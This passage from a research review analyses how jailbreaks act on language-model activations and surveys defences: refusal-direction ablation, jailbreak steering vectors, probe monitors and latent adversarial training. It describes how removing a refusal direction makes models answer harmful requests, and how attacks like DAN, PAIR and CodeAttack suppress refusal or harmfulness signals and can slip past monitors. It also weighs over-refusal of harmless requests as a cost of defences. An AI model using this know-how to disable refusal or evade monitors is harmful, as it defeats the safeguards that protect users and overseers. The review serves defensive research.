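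Adaptive linear methods can also work well as defences, so an effective defence evidently doesn't need a nonlinear probe. In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) pushed activations along two fixed directions, one related to refusal and one to harmfulness, with strengths that depended on the input. Averaged over seven kinds of jailbreak, the share of attacks that failed rose from 38% to 92% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 41% to 92% on Qwen-2.5-7B. On the same two models, the MLP defence of Kirch and colleagues had almost no effect at the middle layer. The tests are too different to rank the methods, and using two directions may explain part of *AdaSteer*'s gain.

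### Only eight directions

The MLP probe's small size also limits how nonlinear its perturbations can be. This too is analysis, and it follows from the probe's design. Of the eight hidden units, only those with positive sums are active, and the gradient is a weighted sum of their weight vectors:

∂p/∂h = Σ aₖuₖ, summed over the active units

Here uₖ is the weight vector of unit k, and aₖ is the weight that the probe gives to that unit's output. Every push lies within the space spanned by these eight vectors, which covers at most eight of Gemma's 3,072 dimensions. As long as the same units stay active, only the size and sign of the push can change.

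If nearly all tokens activate the same units, the MLP method is in practice a linear method with adaptive strength. If the active units vary a lot between tokens, the method can push different tokens in different directions, which a single linear push cannot do. Counting the active units for each token would distinguish these cases, as would comparing the method with an adaptive push along one well-chosen direction.

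Even if varying the direction helped, that wouldn't show that jailbreak features in particular are nonlinear. Shafran and Geva found that the direction that best promotes an ordinary concept differs greatly from one context to another. In most of their models, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A perturbation that adapts its direction might therefore work better for many kinds of behaviour.

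### Harmless requests and actual jailbreaks

A defence is of little use if it makes the model refuse everything. A good MMLU score doesn't rule out excessive refusal, because a model can pick the right answers on a multiple-choice test and still refuse harmless requests that sound risky. Kirch and colleagues measured compliance with harmless requests only in the 2024 version. They reported the ratio of harmless to harmful compliance, which was 10.2 with the MLP defence, 5.5 with the linear defence and 4.2 for the unmodified model.

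A higher ratio means a more selective model, but it can rise even when the model becomes less helpful. Multiplying each ratio by the rate of compliance with harmful requests gives the rate for harmless ones, which is about 71% for unchanged Gemma, 66% with the linear defence and 61% with the MLP defence. These figures are rough because the published percentages are rounded, but they suggest that the MLP defence made Gemma refuse noticeably more harmless requests. The 2025 version has no such test, so it is unclear how much less helpful Gemma became when its compliance with harmful requests fell to zero.

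The tests also used plain requests, so they don't show whether the defence stops jailbreaks. A role-play or an encoded request may produce activations far from those of a plain request, so the same perturbation could be too weak or point the wrong way. This matters especially for new attack methods, for which the probes often made poor predictions.

Both methods require access to the model's activations while it runs. Developers have this access, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. People who can only send prompts to a commercial chatbot don't, so they can't use the offensive perturbation to jailbreak it.

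## Other evidence on shared mechanisms, and what it means for defences

The probes of Kirch and colleagues often failed on attack methods missing from their training data, which suggests that different methods work differently. Two studies from June 2024 had suggested a shared mechanism instead. Both changed the models' activations directly and found that simple directions control refusal across many requests or attacks.

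### The case for a shared mechanism

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, including Gemma-7B-IT. For each model, they averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. They did this at every layer and several token positions, then kept the difference that controlled refusal best. If r is this "refusal direction", scaled to length one, the following change removes it from an activation vector h:

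h′ = h − (r·h)r

When the researchers removed the direction, the models answered many harmful requests that they had refused. When the researchers added it instead, the models refused harmless requests, such as one about the benefits of yoga. On one set of harmful requests, removing the direction raised Qwen 7B's rate of harmful answers from 7% to 79%. Llama-2 7B's rate rose from 0% to 23% with its standard safety instructions, but reached 80% without them.

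This shows that removing one direction can switch refusal off, but not that jailbreaks work by suppressing that direction. Arditi and colleagues tested the second claim with one optimised suffix on one small model. The suffix lowered the refusal signal at the last token to about the level for harmless requests, while random text of the same length left it high.

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) applied 25 attack methods to 352 harmful requests on four older chat models: Qwen1.5-14B, MPT-7B and two sizes of Vicuna. For each method that worked well, they averaged the difference in activations between the jailbreak prompts and the plain requests. They then subtracted this "jailbreak vector" from the model's activations while it answered prompts that had previously jailbroken it, 20 from each effective method.

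All of these prompts had worked before, so the starting success rate was 100%. Subtracting one method's vector cut it to between 0% and 14%, depending on the method and model, while subtracting a random vector of the same length cut it only to between 57% and 71%. Only one in 12 to 14 of the prompts used the vector's own method, so most of the drop came from prompts that used other methods. Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests produced harmful answers 27% to 93% of the time, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector. Kirch and colleagues describe this kind of control over the model as limited, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

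Ball and colleagues also found that the vectors resemble one another, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. This is weaker evidence, because every vector starts from the same point, the average for plain requests. Suppose the averages for role-play, code and plain requests form an equilateral triangle. The vectors from plain requests to the other two then meet at 60 degrees, so their cosine similarity is 0.5, even though role-play and code are no closer to each other than to plain requests.

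The steering results can't be dismissed this way, but they have more than one explanation. Every jailbreak vector points from requests the model usually refuses to requests it often answers, so subtracting any of them may restore refusal, even if the attacks had disabled it in different ways. Kirch and colleagues' own perturbations also suggest some shared control over compliance, since they used probes trained mostly on jailbreaks but still changed the answers to plain requests.

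### One refusal direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation. They started with a random vector and adjusted it to meet three goals. Adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests, removing it should make the model answer harmful ones, and removing it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

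In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, this search found not just single directions but whole cones of them. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ with weights that aren't negative:

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, where every λ ≥ 0

All the tested models had refusal cones with up to five dimensions, although some directions in the larger cones had much weaker effects.

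Perpendicular directions can still belong to the same mechanism, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a perpendicular one also weakened in later layers. They therefore added the requirement that removing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged, and still found several directions that met it. On Gemma-2-2B, removing at least four of these together produced more harmful answers than removing the direction obtained by averaging.

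This is good evidence that several partly independent mechanisms support refusal, so different attack methods could disable different ones. But the search finds directions that *can* control refusal, which may not be the ones that ordinary jailbreaks change. An optimised suffix suppressed one of the independent directions, but the researchers had designed it to do that.

A cone doesn't make refusal nonlinear, because it consists of directions that several linear probes could detect. The presence of several directions could also partly explain why Kirch and colleagues' MLP perturbations often work better than pushes along a single direction.

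*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from rejecting hateful requests to pointing out that a question is incomplete. The cosine similarities between directions were again typically 0.4 to 0.6. Joad and colleagues took this as a sign that the directions are distinct, though Ball and colleagues had interpreted the same range as showing similarity.

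Adding any of the 11 directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The choice of direction mostly affected the form of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. Removing the safety direction largely stopped safety refusals, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities.

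*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar result for parts of the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B. Removing one part at a late layer lowered formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. The model deflected in another 15% of cases, for example by changing the topic, and only 10% of the answers were neither refusals nor deflections. Changing a refusal feature can therefore alter the wording of a refusal without jailbreaking the model.

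### Harmfulness without refusal

A model's activations can mark a request as harmful even when the model is about to comply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the end of the user's request with those at the end of the whole prompt, after the closing formatting tokens. Activations at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

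Zhao and colleagues tested whether these directions have different effects by asking models if a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at no. On jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some attack methods.

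*HARC* (2026) describes three attacks with three different effects on these signals in the prompt:

- DAN, a role-play attack, suppresses refusal but leaves the harmfulness signal intact.
- PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request, suppresses harmfulness while the refusal signal remains active.
- CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, suppresses both.

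This supports part of each view. The attacks differ in what they change, as Kirch and colleagues argue, but two simple directions are enough to describe the differences. Three attacks are too few to show that the same two directions would cover most others.

### One prompt that works on many models

Researchers also say that a jailbreak prompt "transfers" when it works on more than one model. Kirch and colleagues tested a separate question, whether many attack methods work through the same feature inside a model. Two models could share ten separate weaknesses, one for each of ten attack methods. Every prompt would then transfer between the models, even though neither model had a universal feature.

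Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, studied how jailbreaks transfer between 20 open-weight models. They applied 33 attack methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers per prompt from each model. For each pair of models, they asked how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted its success on the other.

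They measured the models' similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts. In each model, they linked every prompt to the 100 others with the closest activations. Similarity is the number of links that appear in both models, divided by the number that appear in at least one. A high score means that the models arrange ordinary prompts in similar ways, even if the activation vectors themselves differ.

No pair of very similar models had poor jailbreak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had good transfer too. Angell and colleagues then trained some models to imitate others' answers to harmless requests. This raised both similarity and transfer, so the link is probably not just due to similar safety training. Role-play attacks transferred much more often than ciphers.

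"Shared representations" here means that two models represent the same prompts similarly, not that role-play and ciphers act through the same feature. The result is therefore compatible with separate features for each attack. It fits less well with Kirch and colleagues' suggestion that the features are specific to each model.

However, models differ even when developers train them the same way. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 small models the same safety training and recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. For two copies of the same pretrained model, these rates correlated at 0.984. For models pretrained on the same data with a different random seed, the correlation fell to 0.811. When the data also differed, it was only slightly lower, at 0.779.

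A correlation of 0.811 still means many of the same prompts work on both models. But the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs of models pretrained with different seeds. Some of the differences Kirch and colleagues found between their five models may therefore come from chance in pretraining rather than from the models' designs or safety training.

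Direct changes to activations transfer between models less well than prompts do. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that such changes jailbroke the models they were designed for but failed on others. Models receive prompts in the same language, but their activations are arranged differently.

### How the findings could fit together

Differences between models can't explain the whole conflict. Gemma-7B-IT has a direction that controls refusal, yet Kirch and colleagues' linear probes did badly on held-out attacks against the same model.

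A likelier explanation is that refusal and jailbreak success are different things. The failed jailbreaks include requests that the model couldn't decode, so a refusal direction could work the same way across all attacks and still predict success poorly.

Attacks could also differ early and converge later. Role-play and a programming task might change different signals in the prompt but lead to the same kind of compliant opening in the response. Kirch and colleagues would miss this convergence if it happened after the prompt's last token. Their main probes could also miss it if it happened only in the last few layers, because those probes used an average of all the layers.

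A direct test would be to compute the refusal and harmfulness directions for Kirch and colleagues' five models and measure how well each direction predicts jailbreak success within each attack method. If one direction ranked successes above failures for nearly all methods, the case for a shared mechanism would be much stronger. If the best direction changed from one method to another, that would support their conclusion.

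### Activation monitors and new attacks

Kirch and colleagues call for more adaptive defences because a monitor trained on known attacks may miss new ones. They leave open whether any defence will generalise to future attacks.

A monitor's strengths and weaknesses depend heavily on what it is trained to detect. Zhao and colleagues built a detector for harmfulness, which can learn from plain requests and doesn't need examples of every attack method. On persuasion attacks against Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. But it could miss attacks such as PAIR that suppress the harmfulness signal it relies on.

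False alarms matter as much as missed attacks, because most requests to a public chatbot are harmless. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) presents a defence that bypasses layers where the activations strongly suggest a jailbreak. It stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. At that rate, it would disrupt the answers to about 60,000 of every million harmless requests.

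Google DeepMind has deployed activation probes in Gemini to detect misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes for harmful cyber requests under conditions that resemble real use. Existing designs trained on short inputs performed poorly on long ones. New designs helped with length, but broad generalisation also required varied training data. These results agree with Kirch and colleagues' finding that good performance on familiar data is weak evidence of performance under new conditions, but they also suggest that developers can improve generalisation.

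### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's earlier safeguards used separate classifiers that read text, not activations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these classifiers resisted a varied set of jailbreaks, including strategies absent from training. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and, according to Anthropic, increased the computation required by 23.7%.

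The newer system, described by Cunningham and colleagues (2026) in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, adds a linear probe. The probe monitors every exchange while the model writes its answer and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. It flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*. The final decision combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

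Frequent false alarms from such a probe are acceptable because the second stage checks them. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so the false-alarm rate could be lower. The system also used 40 times less computation than a baseline classifier that processed every exchange.

In more than 1,700 hours of adversarial testing, nobody found a single attack that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Anthropic calls one strategy that works for many questions a "universal jailbreak", a term unrelated to whether jailbreaks share a universal feature. An attack that worked on only a few questions wouldn't count as universal, so the result doesn't measure what share of attacks were detected.

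These results don't contradict the held-out failures that Kirch and colleagues report, because the monitors have an easier task in one respect. An attacker can disguise a request in many ways, but a useful harmful answer usually has to contain the harmful information. A monitor that reads the answer can look for that information, whatever the prompt looked like. *HARC* reports that the harmfulness and refusal signals return strongly during answers to DAN and PAIR attacks. They return too late for the model to switch to refusing, but a separate monitor could still stop the answer. CodeAttack produces a weaker signal, so it may be harder to catch this way.

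If the first-stage probe doesn't flag a new attack, the larger classifier never examines it and can't correct the mistake. Researchers at Anthropic who tested similar probes in 2025 said these probes still needed testing against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### Training against changes to activations

Latent adversarial training tries to make the model itself more robust without listing attacks in advance. Abhay Sheshadri, Casper and others developed a version for language models, and Kirch and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their perturbations. Ordinary adversarial training collects jailbreak prompts and trains the model to refuse them. The latent version works on the activations:

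1. Give the model a harmful request and search for a limited change to its activations that makes a harmful answer more likely.
2. Keep the change in place and adjust the model's weights so that it refuses anyway.
3. Repeat with new changes, and include harmless requests in the training so that the model stays useful.

Role-play and cipher jailbreaks both have to act through the model's activations. Training against a wide range of changes to those activations could therefore protect against both, even if they exploit different features and neither appears in the training data. Such training fits the conclusions of Kirch and colleagues better than a defence along one fixed direction does.

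The protection still depends on which changes the search finds. An attack could shift the activations further than the training allowed, or in a direction the search did not cover. A fair evaluation therefore needs attack methods that were not used to develop the defence, and harmless requests to check for excessive refusal.
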